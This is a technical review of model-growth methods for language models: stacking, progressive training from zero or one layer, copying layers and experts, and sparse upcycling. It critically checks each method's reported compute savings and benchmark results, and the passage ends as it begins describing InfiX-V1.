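Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, found that some stacked models reason better than ordinary models with the same loss, so loss may not capture everything that stacking changes. Their method, MIDAS, adds a few layers at a time by copying the block in the middle of the network. A 24-layer model is trained in six stages, starting with 4 layers and adding 4 at each later stage. In the version below, the number of training steps in each stage is proportional to the square of the stage number, so the full model gets about 40% of the steps.

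Every model was trained on 500 billion tokens. MIDAS was 24% faster than training from scratch at the two smaller sizes and 26% faster at the largest, cutting training time by 19% and 21%. The last three columns are test scores. Closed-book questions test what a model remembers, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer.

| Model | Loss | Closed-book | Open-book | Math word problems |
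|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, from scratch | 1.996 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 23.5 |
| 1B, MIDAS | 2.009 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| 2B, from scratch | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| 2B, MIDAS | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 8B, from scratch | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| 8B, MIDAS | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

The improvement on math word problems is large at every model size. On open-book questions it shrinks from 3 points to 0.4 as the models get larger, and closed-book questions show no consistent gain. The models used a calculator for the math problems, but MIDAS also did better without one. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of harder school math problems, the 8B MIDAS model solved 15.2% and the baseline 12.3%.

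Saunshi and colleagues also wrote simple artificial tasks to isolate the skills involved. In one, a model reads a list such as a = 3, b = 8, c = a, d = b, and has to give the value of c. After fine-tuning on 64 examples of harder versions, the model trained with MIDAS was over 20 percentage points more accurate than the baseline.

The choice of layers again mattered. Gradual stacking, an earlier method, copies the last block instead of the middle one. With the same schedule, it scored 17.3 on the math word problems at the smallest size, below the baseline's 23.5, so stacking does not always improve reasoning.

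The losses alone are weak evidence that MIDAS saves compute. A baseline trained on about 400 billion tokens would have used the same compute as MIDAS, and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests that its loss would have been only about 0.01 higher than after 500 billion. MIDAS's final loss was 0.013 higher than the full baseline's at the smallest model size and 0.003 higher at the two larger sizes. So at equal compute, MIDAS probably gave no improvement in loss at the smallest size and a small improvement at the other two. The 1.1-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues stacked had a loss 0.053 lower than its baseline's at equal compute. The methods and data differ, but unfinished schedules may explain some of that larger improvement.

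### What the copied layers do

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, repeated the MIDAS experiment with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, ending their runs with a cooldown, the final decay of the learning rate. They also tested LIDAS, a variant that copies the layers around the exact middle of the network instead of the nearest whole block. At the larger size, LIDAS matched the baseline's loss of 1.96 with 23% less compute. It scored 18.6% on math word problems and 47.3% on the artificial reasoning tasks, compared with 13.8% and 34.8% for the baseline. MIDAS scored between the two on both. At the smaller size, MIDAS was slightly worse than the baseline on the artificial tasks.

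The later layers of ordinary transformers often contribute little to the output, a problem known as the curse of depth. Kapl and colleagues measured this by training a small adapter to read an answer from each layer. On a variable-assignment task, the 24-layer baseline reached nearly its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. Grown models therefore seem to make better use of the same number of layers.

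The copying also leaves a pattern in the attention steps in the middle of the grown models, which repeats every four layers, the size of the copied block. In each of these blocks, the third layer draws directly on the output of almost all the earlier layers. Swapping two neighbouring four-layer blocks harms a grown model relatively little, but harms the baseline much more. Reversing the order of layers, especially across the boundary between two blocks, damages the grown model badly.

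These patterns support a conjecture by Saunshi and colleagues that stacked models resemble looped models, which run the same layers several times. The copied layers in a stacked model start with identical weights, which can then diverge but remain similar at the end of training. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that looped models also reason better than ordinary models with the same loss, but did not settle why. Looping may suit problems that require repeating the same operation, such as following a chain of assignments. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), looped models learned a task of this kind that ordinary models failed to learn even with eight times as many parameters.

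Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) tested the connection directly in *From Growing to Looping*. They repeated a block of four middle layers in finished models while the models answered questions. This as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a task that involved copying words, although they had never trained with loops. The baseline rarely improved. The first repetition helped most, two usually gave the best result, and more than two often reduced accuracy.

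They also trained the models with one such repetition during a cooldown that contained more mathematics. LIDAS then solved 17.4% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 12.6% for the baseline. This is good evidence that growing a model in the middle changes how it computes, and that the change helps with multi-step problems. But all of these models are small and weak at mathematics by current standards, and none of the experiments tested whether the advantage remains after the extensive reasoning training that developers now give their models.

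## Starting from zero or one layer

*Stacking Your Transformers* recommended making a model two to four times as deep. In *Deep Progressive Training*, Bu (2025) instead trained a model with no transformer layers, or only one, for 80% of the run and then added all the other layers in a single step. In the largest experiment, a model that grew from zero layers to 60 finished with almost the same validation loss as a 7-billion-parameter model that had 60 layers throughout. Bu reports that this saved about 80% of total compute, compared with the 35% that stacking saved at that size.

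A transformer with zero layers is little more than a table that turns each token into a list of numbers and an output layer that turns that list into scores for the next token. Without attention, it can use only the current token and its position, so it can learn that "York" often follows "New" but can't learn patterns that depend on earlier words.

### The cost of a run in two phases

By the formula in the first section, a run of T steps that grows at step τ takes 6B × (τ × N(small) + (T − τ) × N(large)) operations, with B tokens per step. Dividing this by the baseline's 6B × T × N(large) gives

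share of baseline compute = (τ/T) × N(small)/N(large) + (1 − τ/T)

Bu's zero-layer base model had 0.15 billion parameters, and it grew to 7 billion at 80% of the run:

0.8 × 0.15/7 + 0.2 = 0.017 + 0.2 ≈ 0.22

Training used about 22% of the baseline's compute, almost all of it in the last fifth of the run. The base model was this small because nearly all the weights of a large transformer are in its layers. At the width Bu used, 3,072, each layer has about 113 million weights.

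Small models save less, because the token table is a larger share of their weights. The table below applies the formula to both sizes that Bu trained for the full length.

| Grown model | Base model | Share of baseline compute | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 60 layers | Zero layers, 0.15 billion | 22% | Within 0.2% of baseline |
| 7 billion, 60 layers | One layer, 0.27 billion | 23% | Within 0.2% |
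| 124 million, 12 layers | Zero layers, 39 million | 45% | Within 0.5% |
| 124 million, 12 layers | One layer, 46 million | 50% | Within 0.5% |

Bu describes a fivefold gain at both sizes, but at 124 million parameters this holds only if the compute used to train the base model is left out. Including it reduces the gain to about 2.2 times. The small difference in loss also matters more at this size. Loss falls so slowly late in a long run that, by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 0.5% difference could correspond to almost a fifth of the training tokens. Allowing for that would reduce the saving from 55% to about 45%. At 7 billion parameters, the same correction is only a few percent.

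The version of the paper that Bu presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 adds scaling fits for models with the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 designs, up to 2 billion parameters. In these fits, compute efficiency improves by 3 to 5 times, and the gain rises with model size. Some of that rise would occur even if growth worked equally well at every size. If the model is always grown 80% of the way through training, the gain can't exceed five times, and it approaches that limit as the base model becomes a smaller fraction of the full model.

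Both runs process the same amount of text, and the grown model's run uses less compute only because most of that text passes through a tiny network. The method therefore doesn't help a developer who is short of text rather than processors.

### Mixing time

The new layers start with random weights, so the loss jumps when they are added. It then falls until it meets the baseline's loss curve. Bu calls this period the mixing time. A shorter mixing time lets a developer grow the model later, which saves more compute.

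Bu tested growing GPT-2-style language models and ResNets (convolutional networks for images) at every tenth of the training run. Under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) learning-rate schedule, the timing made almost no difference. One-layer language models grown at 10% and 60% of the run both needed about 30,000 steps, or 16 billion tokens, to match a 12-layer baseline. Only models grown too close to the final decay failed to catch up fully.

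Under a cosine schedule, the mixing time depended heavily on when the model grew. Language models did not catch up if they grew halfway through training or later, while under WSD they could grow as late as about 80% of the way through. For ResNets, the limits were about 70% under cosine and about 80% under WSD.

The mixing time depends on the amount of data rather than the number of steps. When Bu quadrupled the batch size after growth, the model reached a similar final loss in far fewer steps.

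These results suggest a simple way to schedule growth. The developer trains a baseline and a second model that grows right after the warmup, and stops both when their losses meet. This gives the mixing time, which the developer subtracts from the step where the constant phase ends to find the latest step for growth. In Bu's runs of 600,000 steps, the learning rate began to fall at step 540,000 and mixing took about 40,000 steps, so growth at step 480,000 left a margin of about 20,000 steps. At full size, the two test runs would add roughly 15% of the baseline's compute, but Bu found that the mixing time hardly changed with model size, so smaller test models may be enough.

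Bu also compared base models of 0, 1, 2, 6 and 18 layers in 150 runs, with three final sizes and ten growth times. Starting with a deeper base model did not make it possible to grow the model later in training. At 60% of the run, growing from one layer worked about as well as growing from six, but for a 12-layer final model, the formula gives 62% of the baseline's compute when starting from one layer and 80% when starting from six.

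Growing in two steps brought no benefit for the same reason. A model grown from zero layers to 2 and then to 12 ended with a similar loss to one grown straight from zero to 12, but used more compute.

### A bound on the loss

Bu also offers a theoretical account, based on gradient descent on a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl. The theory gives an upper limit on the loss for each kind of run. Subtracting the baseline's limit from the grown model's leaves two terms:

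R × (L(small) − L(large)) + (‖x(τ) − x*‖² − ‖x(0) − x*‖²) / 2S

L(small) and L(large) are the lowest losses the small and large models can reach. S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and R is the share of that sum used before growth. The weights of the new layers are x(τ) just after growth and x(0) at the start of the baseline's run, and x* stands for their best values.

The first term is the penalty for training a model that is too small. It weights each step by its learning rate, so growing early or using a low learning rate before growth reduces the penalty. The second term measures whether the new layers start closer to their best values than the baseline's layers did. It is zero if both start with random weights, and negative if copying gives a better start than random weights, which lowers the limit.

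The first term shows why the schedule matters. If a WSD schedule lowers the learning rate linearly over the last 20% of the run, the first 80% of the run accounts for about 89% of the learning rate summed over all steps. A cosine schedule reaches the same share by 58% of the run because its rate is highest early on. This roughly agrees with the finding that language models had to grow before the halfway point under a cosine schedule.

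The theory is much worse at explaining why the final gap is so small. A model that sees one token at a time has a far higher loss than a 60-layer transformer, so 80% or 90% of the difference would be much more than the actual gap of 0.2%. The limit applies to an average of the weights over the whole run, including the period when the model was small, whereas a developer uses only the final weights. It is also the difference between two upper limits, so the actual difference between the two losses could exceed it. The formula is best used as a guide to which choices help.

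### Preserving the function and learning quickly

A jump in loss is easy to avoid, since a new layer whose weights are all zero leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But such a layer can't learn. Write its correction as W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is an activation function with φ(0) = 0, and let δ be the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Then

gradient for W₂ = δ φ(W₁x)ᵀ

gradient for W₁ = (W₂ᵀδ ⊙ φ′(W₁x)) xᵀ

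where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With both matrices at zero, both gradients are zero, and neither matrix ever moves.

Bu connects this problem to muP, a set of rules for scaling weights and updates so that the same learning rate works for small and large models. The rules require each matrix to keep the typical size of the numbers passing through it roughly constant, which a matrix of zeros cannot do. Random and copied layers can meet this requirement. They raise the loss at first, but they learn quickly and let a developer keep the same learning rate after growing the model.

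However, a developer can sometimes preserve the model's function and still have the new layers learn quickly. Bu tested two ways of copying a trained layer and setting only part of it to zero, both of which preserved the function. When the zeros were in the normalisation steps, as in Shen and colleagues' method, the new layers learned slowly. When the zeros were in the last matrix of each part of the layer, the model converged as fast as with plain copying and had no jump in loss.

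The difference comes from the gradients. If W₂ is zero but W₁ holds trained weights, W₂ starts to change at the first step and W₁ soon after. If the normalisation step multiplies everything by zero, W₁ receives no input, and at first only the normalisation scale can change. This agrees with the result in *Stacking Your Transformers* that copied layers with zeros in their last matrices trained almost as fast as stacked ones.

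Preserving the function slows learning only if the zero-initialized weights block the gradients. A zero-layer base model has no trained layer to copy, so Bu's recipe uses random layers despite the resulting jump in loss.

### How much the experiments show

Bu tested whether a short run from scratch would do as well as growth, since the first baseline might have trained for longer than it needed to. A second baseline trained for only 120,000 steps, as long as the grown model trained after growth, with the same learning rates. The grown model reached a clearly lower loss than this second baseline, so it did benefit from the base model.

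That control used less compute than the grown model because it left out the base model's training. At 7 billion parameters, that training adds only about 9%, which hardly matters. At 124 million, it more than doubles the compute, so a fair control would have trained for 45% of the full run instead of 20%.

The benefit is still surprising when the base model has zero layers. Only the token table and a few other weights carry over, about 2% of the 7-billion-parameter model. The other 98% start from random numbers with a fifth of the run left. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the same compute as the grown model would finish with a loss about 10% above the full baseline's, compared with 0.2% for the grown model. Either a trained token table helps a great deal, or the baseline gained unusually little from most of its training.

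The learning rate is one reason to suspect that the baseline was weak. Bu chose a peak rate of 0.01 based on runs of 25,000 steps, then used it in runs of 600,000 steps. The 7-billion-parameter run also used batches one-eighth the usual size, and smaller batches generally need a lower rate. If 0.01 was too high, the baseline's loss may have levelled off early, making it easy for the grown model to catch up. Both models used the same rate, but a lower one might have helped the baseline more than the grown model.

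Repetition in the training data raises a bigger question. The language models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with only about 9 billion tokens. With the settings Bu lists, the 124-million-parameter run processed about 315 billion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter, so it went through the collection about 35 times. The last fifth of the run alone covered it seven times, which gave the deep model many chances to learn from text that its shallow predecessor had already processed.

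In a typical large training run, most of the text appears only once or a few times. A zero-layer model would process 80% of it and learn little beyond which tokens tend to follow each other. The deep model would never see most of the facts in that text. Bu's experiments can't show how much this would harm the final model. This possible harm is the main reason to doubt that an 80% saving would carry over to a frontier model.

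Training on more tokens per parameter also allows later growth. Bu's scaling fits used 50 and 100 tokens per parameter, well above the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Suppose a 2-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion tokens for mixing before the learning rate falls over the last 10% of the run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the run has 200 billion tokens, and the model can grow as late as 82% of the way through. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run has 40 billion tokens, so the model must grow by the halfway point and the saving can't exceed 50%.

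The 7-billion-parameter run is an exception to this pattern. If it had the same 600,000 steps as the smaller run, it would have processed about 39 billion tokens, or fewer than 6 per parameter. Only 8 billion would have come after growth, half of what the 12-layer models needed for mixing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that mixing time depends on the number of tokens and not on model size, so the headline result needs to be repeated and reported in more detail.

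### The conflict over one-layer base models

In *Stacking Your Transformers*, by contrast, a one-layer base model did worse than training from scratch. Differences in how compute is counted do not explain the disagreement. *Stacking Your Transformers* includes the base model's compute, although Bu lists it among the papers that do not. That compute is also small, since training a one-layer model on 10 billion tokens takes about as much as training the full model on less than half a billion. If the grown model had caught up with the baseline at the same number of tokens, as Bu's models did, it would have been almost 10 billion tokens ahead at equal compute.

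The learning-rate schedule probably isn't the main reason. Du and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which Bu found makes growth harder, but they grew their models early, when the learning rate on a cosine schedule planned for a long run is still close to its peak. Bu's own models also mixed well after early growth.

The way Du and colleagues added layers may matter more. Repeating one trained layer 32 times applies nearly the same correction 32 times, which could push the numbers passed between layers far outside their usual range. Random layers don't have this problem. However, Bu found that copying also worked from a one-layer base, so the optimiser may have contributed. Bu used a variant of Muon with learning rates that carry over between model sizes. In a separate comparison, it reached a lower loss than AdamW at every compute budget. Du and colleagues also drew their text from a much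 larger collection, SlimPajama, with 627 billion tokens, so their grown models could not make up for the early text by seeing it repeatedly.

No published experiment seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

### A smaller gain on fresh text

No other team appears to have repeated Bu's 7-billion-parameter experiment either. The closest independent evidence is *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026). They trained on web text without repeating it, and tuned the learning rate, the number of tokens and other settings separately for each design. They trained their standard transformer on only 5 tokens per parameter, and their grown models on 7 or 8.

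Each network had an opening block, a core and a closing block. The grown models started with two cores, which were copied to make four at a point between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training. Growing too early or too late gave a higher loss.

With the rest of the design unchanged, growth made training 1.09 times as efficient at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.16 times as efficient at 10²⁰, saving about 8% and 14% of the computation. At 10²⁰ operations, the grown models were 1.55 times as efficient as a standard transformer, but much of that gain came from their greater depth and from an extra step between blocks that normalises the numbers and adds back the first block's output.

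Chen and colleagues suggest that a network learns simple patterns first and can't yet use all of its layers early in training. If deeper networks waste a larger share of their layers, growth should save more as models get larger. Their measurements support that. A 7.4-billion-parameter model, trained with eight times the compute of their largest earlier runs, did slightly better than they had predicted.

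Both papers therefore find that late growth works and that the gain rises with scale, but they differ greatly on how large the gain is. Much of the difference comes from the size of the starting model. The 7.4-billion-parameter model began with 5 billion parameters, so by the two-phase formula, growing it 80% of the way through the run could save at most about 26% of a full-size run's compute. Neither paper tested growth from zero or one layer on fresh text, so Bu's larger figure still has to be tested that way.

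## Enlarging models that are already fully trained

In most of the growth steps described so far, the developer trained a base model in order to grow it, and either grew it early or kept it small enough to train with little compute. A developer who wants to enlarge a finished model has already spent the compute to train it fully. The model's layers have taken on different roles, and its learning rate has usually decayed.

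In *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints* (later retitled *Beyond Sunk Costs*), Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied this case for mixtures of experts. Their smaller base model had 3.5 billion parameters, of which 0.7 billion were active on each token. They trained it on about 400 billion tokens, saved it at regular intervals, and grew many of the saved versions.

### Copying layers in place

Wang, Ding and colleagues prefer to add depth by interposition, which puts each copied layer right after its original, rather than by stacking. They base this preference on how the average weight norm varies across the layers of fully trained models. It is small and uneven in the first layers, rises gradually through the middle and often dips slightly at the end. They found a similar upward trend in several openly released models, including Mixtral-8x7B.

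Suppose a model has three layers with norms of 1, 2 and 3. Interposition gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, which still rises. Stacking gives 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, which drops suddenly halfway. The hypothesis is that this drop harms the model. The drop could also be just a sign of a simpler problem. An interposed copy receives nearly the same input as its original, whereas stacking feeds the last layer's output into a copy of the first layer, which was not trained on such input.

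Early in training, the layers have not yet diverged much, so the order should matter less. The table shows results for models grown to 6.7 billion parameters. Half of each score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and half from six other multiple-choice tests. Random guessing would score about 29. Each score is the average of three evaluations, the last made 59 billion tokens after growth.

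| Base model's training | Tokens per active parameter | Interposition | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion tokens | 12 | 39.3 | 39.5 |
| 17 billion | 24 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
| 25 billion | 36 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| 34 billion | 48 | 41.6 | 39.8 |
| 101 billion | 143 | 45.1 | 42.9 |

Interposition performs better once the base model has been trained past about one compute-optimal budget, or 20 tokens per active parameter. Most of its lead in the last row comes from MMLU, where it was 3.9 points ahead, compared with 0.5 points on the other tests. It also performed better when the base model was made four times as deep, and it led by about one point in a short test on a model with 17 billion parameters.

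*Stacking Your Transformers* had found that stacking beat interposition for base models trained on only 10 billion tokens. Stacking's lead appeared late in those runs, so interposition's lead in the table might also narrow with longer training after growth. The developers of InfiX-V1 saw no clear gain from interposition and used stacking.

Neither order preserves the model's function exactly, but interposition did little immediate damage. The base model scored 40.1 after 101 billion tokens, and the grown model scored 39.4 before any further training. The size of the drop depends on where the model normalises its activations. Most current transformers normalise the input to each step and add the step's output to the unnormalised input, so running a layer twice changes the total only modestly. In a version that normalised after the addition, as BERT does, interposition reduced the score from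 37.4 to 29.1, which is no better than guessing.

### Copying experts

To widen a model, Wang, Ding and colleagues copy every expert and double the number of experts the router picks for each token. Suppose the router originally picked two experts, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Each copy gets the same router score as its original, so the router now picks both experts and their copies, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the weighted sum of their outputs stays the same.

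Identical experts that are always chosen together would stay identical, like Net2Net's copied units. The remedy is to add random noise to the new experts and their router weights, with 1% of the original weights' standard deviation. After 20,000 further steps, the model with noise scored 45.5 and the one without it 44.5, though their training losses were similar. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the noise is crucial, because the difference averaged only 0.4 points over the last three evaluations, and the scores often moved by more than that between evaluations.

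Adding experts and activating more of them both seem to be necessary. Doubling the number of experts without activating more of them gave a worse model. Activating more experts without adding any helped at first, but then progress slowed. Depth growth generally gave better scores than width growth, but used slightly more compute per token.

### Equal extra compute and equal total compute

Wang, Ding and colleagues compared depth growth with training the larger model from scratch. They first matched the extra compute (about 3 × 10²⁰ operations), then the total compute, in which case growing the model later left less compute for training the grown model. The table gives the final score for the first comparison and the average score over the last few evaluations for the second.

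| Base model's training | Equal extra compute | Equal total compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 38.79 | 45.82 |
| 34 billion tokens | 42.07 | 46.99 |
| 101 billion | 46.00 | 47.29 |
| 201 billion | 47.20 | 46.47 |
| 268 billion | 47.81 | 45.37 |
| 369 billion | 48.99 | not tested |

With equal extra compute, growth scores clearly higher, by 48.99 to 38.79 at best. But the base model behind that result already scored 47.91 before it grew, so growing it added about one point. Nearly all of the ten-point lead came from the base model's earlier training.

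Growth helped more when the base model had been trained on fewer tokens. The version trained on 101 billion tokens improved from 40.1 to 46.0. With the same extra compute but no growth, it would have scored about 42, judging by its training curve. Later versions gained less, perhaps partly because the base model's learning rate had begun to decay after about 300 billion tokens. The grown models all trained at a constant rate, and Wang, Ding and colleagues recommend growing from a version saved before the decay.

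With equal total compute, growing a trained model worked about as well as training from scratch, or slightly better, for most starting points. The scores fluctuate so much that the compute saving is hard to estimate, but the model grown after 101 billion tokens seems to have matched the model trained from scratch with about a quarter less total compute.

Growing the model after 268 billion tokens was too late, with an average of 45.37 against 45.82. But that average includes an evaluation made immediately after growth, and the two models were about level by the last evaluation. The paper's rule of thumb is to spend at least the same order of magnitude of compute after growth as before it. A developer with much less compute left than that should not expect to match a model trained from scratch with the same total compute.

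### From 17 to 70 billion parameters

The largest experiment started from a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters, 2.2 billion of them active, and used about a trillion tokens.

| Stage | Active parameters | Tokens | Score at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion parameters | 2.2 billion | 600 billion | 58.55 |
| 35 billion, after interposition | 3.5 billion | 300 billion | 61.96 |
| 70 billion, after copying experts | 5.6 billion | 100 billion | 64.17 |

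The order of the two growth steps probably matters little. In a smaller test, two models grown to 12 billion parameters in opposite orders still had similar weights after 12,000 more training steps (cosine similarity 0.82).

Wang, Ding and colleagues report that the final model beat one trained from scratch with the same extra compute by 6.18 points, or 10.66% in relative terms. Their detailed results don't include a 35- or 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, so the baseline is unclear. The comparison also leaves out the first 600 billion tokens.

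In a second comparison, which is easier to interpret, the team continued training the 17-billion-parameter model without growing it, using about the same total compute, and it reached 61.71. The grown model therefore scored about 2.5 points higher, but it takes more than twice as much compute per token to run. It is unknown whether a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the same total compute would have done even better.

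### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Upcycling turns a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The developer copies the feed-forward part of a layer several times to make the experts, adds a router with random weights, and keeps everything else. Komatsuzaki and colleagues converted half of the layers this way.

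*Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) writes the result as a weighted sum:

output = P₁E₁(x) + … + P_T E_T(x)

E₁ to E_T are the experts the router picked for this token, and the P's are their weights. At the start, all the experts equal the old feed-forward step, so the output is the same whichever experts the router picks, as long as their weights add up to 1.

Upcycling adds many more parameters than it adds computation. In a typical design with eight experts, two of them active, a dense model with 1 billion parameters becomes a mixture of experts with about 6.25 billion, of which 1.75 billion are active on each token. (These figures leave out the token tables.)

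Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled trained T5 language models and image transformers, converting them from dense models into mixtures of experts. After extra training that used about 50% of the compute spent on the dense originals, the upcycled models significantly outperformed them. They also outperformed mixtures of experts trained from scratch with as much compute as the dense originals. Including the dense training, though, the upcycled models had used about 150% of that amount.

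Later estimates differ on how long the advantage lasts. By the original estimate, a model trained from scratch needs about 120% of the dense model's training budget to catch up, or 2.4 trillion tokens if the dense model was trained on 2 trillion.

In *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open mixture-of-experts model, training from scratch caught up with upcycling much earlier. The developers upcycled OLMo-1B, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, into eight experts and trained it on another 610 billion. An equivalent model trained from scratch matched it after several hundred billion tokens. By the usual estimate, training the dense model had taken about twice as much compute as the entire from-scratch run. The developers trained their released model from scratch, partly because an upcycled model inherits the dense model's design choices, such as how its weights were initialised.

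The developers of Skywork-MoE, another large mixture of experts, also saw the advantage of upcycling disappear with longer training. They recommend upcycling only when the budget for the new model is less than twice the budget spent on the dense one.

### A scaling law for upcycling

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured how the advantage fades. They trained dense models with up to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them after different amounts of training, and fitted this formula to the results:

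loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ is the number used after upcycling, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first factor shrinks as D₁ grows, so a longer-trained dense model gives a lower starting loss. But D₁ also appears in the exponent of D₂, where a larger D₁ makes each additional token less useful.

A mixture of experts upcycled from a dense model that had trained on 100 billion tokens starts well ahead of one trained from scratch, but it improves more slowly. According to the fitted values, each doubling of the training tokens reduces the part of the loss that depends on data by only about 4.5% for the upcycled model, compared with about 11% for the one trained from scratch.

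Liew and colleagues also calculate when training a mixture of experts from scratch gives better results than upcycling. In their comparison, a dense model trains on D tokens and its upcycled version trains on another D, while the from-scratch model trains on only D. For eight experts made from a 1-billion-parameter model, the upcycled and from-scratch models do equally well when D is about 4 billion, and the from-scratch model does better above that. This threshold falls as the model gets larger.

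A dense model trained for far longer than its upcycled version keeps its lead for longer, which helps explain why the crossing in *OLMoE* came so much later. The exact threshold is uncertain because small errors in the fitted constants would change it considerably, but the practical advice fits the other experiments. Upcycling is useful for a short run when a dense model already exists. If none exists, Liew and colleagues recommend training the desired model directly.

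### Why a well-trained start can slow later learning

Liew and colleagues suggest that the copied experts already have nearly the best weights for a dense model, so they do not easily diverge from one another. *OLMoE* gives a similar explanation. Identical experts give the router nothing to choose between, so a mixture of experts has an advantage only if its experts specialise.

The router's gradient makes this precise. Let y be the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, let δ be the gradient of the loss L with respect to y, and let s_i be the router's score for expert i. If the router turns the scores into weights P_i with the standard softmax function, then

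∂L/∂s_i = P_i × δ · (E_i(x) − y)

When all the experts are identical, E_i(x) equals y and the gradient is zero, so the prediction loss cannot train the router to weight one expert above another until the experts differ. They start to differ because each one processes different tokens, but the random router gives them all much the same mixture of text. If the dense model was well trained, the average gradient over such a mixture is already small, so the experts diverge slowly.

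Some developers therefore deliberately alter the copied weights. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a family of multilingual models made by upcycling with a technique called Drop-Upcycling, which re-randomises part of each expert's weights. This discards some of what the original model learned in order to help the experts specialise.

A base model trained for longer starts ahead after growth but then learns more slowly, so it stays ahead unless the run is long enough for the slower learning to outweigh the head start. This is consistent with Wang, Ding and colleagues' finding that more training before growth gives a better final model for the same extra compute. Liew and colleagues' formula predicts the same for short runs.

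### Adding experts to a mixture of experts

If the difficulty lies in the jump from one feed-forward step to many experts, a smaller jump should work better. In *Expert Upcycling*, Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested this by starting from a model that already had experts. In their largest experiment, they grew a model from 32 experts to 64, and from 7 billion parameters to 13 billion. The router still picked two experts per token, so the number of active parameters stayed at about 1 billion.

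The saving here is in processor time. The usual formula for compute shows no saving, because both models use the same number of operations per token. A larger mixture of experts needs more memory and more communication between processors, so the size of the saving depends on the hardware. On the team's hardware, a training step took 4.2 seconds with 64 experts and 2.2 seconds with 32.

The team trained the base model on 380 billion tokens, then trained the grown model on either 190 billion or 380 billion more. They compared it with models that had 32 or 64 experts throughout training. Accuracy is an average over 11 tests.

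| Model | Loss, 190 billion more | Accuracy | Loss, 380 billion more | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts throughout | 1.339 | 48.5 | 1.301 | 52.9 |
| Grown from 32 to 64 | 1.305 | 52.1 | 1.263 | 56.4 |
| 64 experts from scratch | 1.308 | 53.4 | 1.267 | 56.7 |

Dwivedi and colleagues report a saving of about 32% in processor hours, including the base model's training. That figure is for the shorter run, in which the grown model matched the baseline's loss but was 1.3 points less accurate. In the longer run, the two models were almost equally accurate, but only half of the training was done at the smaller size instead of two-thirds, so the saving was about 24% by the paper's formula. For a developer who already has the base model, the shorter run saves about 67%.

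The amount of training after growth mattered most in smaller tests too. With a tenth as much training after growth as before it, the grown model closed 35% of the gap in loss between the 32-expert and 64-expert baselines. With half as much, it closed 84%, and with an equal amount, 98%. These results agree well with Wang, Ding and colleagues' rule of thumb.

Dwivedi and colleagues improved the result by making more copies of the most useful experts, which they identified by gradient size. After a short run, this closed 26.5% of the gap, compared with 8.2% when they copied every expert once. Adding noise did not help, and none of the 20 ways they tried to make the copied experts or their routing more diverse had a meaningful advantage over plain copying. A little noise in the router's biases, different tokens and a mechanism that keeps all the experts in use were enough to make the copies diverge.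 New experts with random weights did much worse, leaving the model with a higher loss than if it had never grown.

Runs that started with a lower loss after growth also tended to finish with a lower loss (rank correlation 0.80). *Landscape-Aware Growing* found the opposite when adding layers, so the starting loss may be a useful guide to the final loss when copying experts but not when adding layers.

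Finally, the team compared the losses (lower is better) from starting with a dense model and from starting with one that had half the final number of experts. In this comparison, the router picked one expert per token.

| Share of experts active in the final model | From a dense model | From half as many experts | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.087 | 3.061 | 3.056 |
| 12.5% | 3.086 | 3.025 | 3.018 |
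| 6.25% | 3.069 | 2.992 | 2.986 |
| 3.13% | 3.049 | 2.808 | 2.788 |

A dense model becomes a worse starting point as the number of experts in the final model grows. This seriously limits upcycling in its original form, because current frontier models tend to have many experts and use only a few per token. Dwivedi and colleagues propose doubling the number of experts repeatedly instead of adding them all at once. *EMO* (2026) also expands the model in stages, each with a planned number of training tokens, because its developers consider a single large step too abrupt and not efficient enough.

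## InfiX-V1 and other large models built by growth

Most growth experiments so far have used models much smaller than those developers now release. *InfiX-V1* describes a much larger model. Its developer, InfiX AI, trained a mixture of experts on 13.36 trillion tokens and grew it four times during training. The final model has 209 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active on each token. In the team's small controlled experiments, one growth step saved about 20% of total compute. The paper's headline claim is a far bigger gain, with the model having roughly eight times the "intelligence per compute" of its best competitor.

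### Four growth steps in one run

InfiX AI started with a shallow, wide model because it expected a deep one to train poorly after gaining more layers. The final model has 42 layers. Every layer except the first has 288 experts, and the router picks 13 of them for each token.

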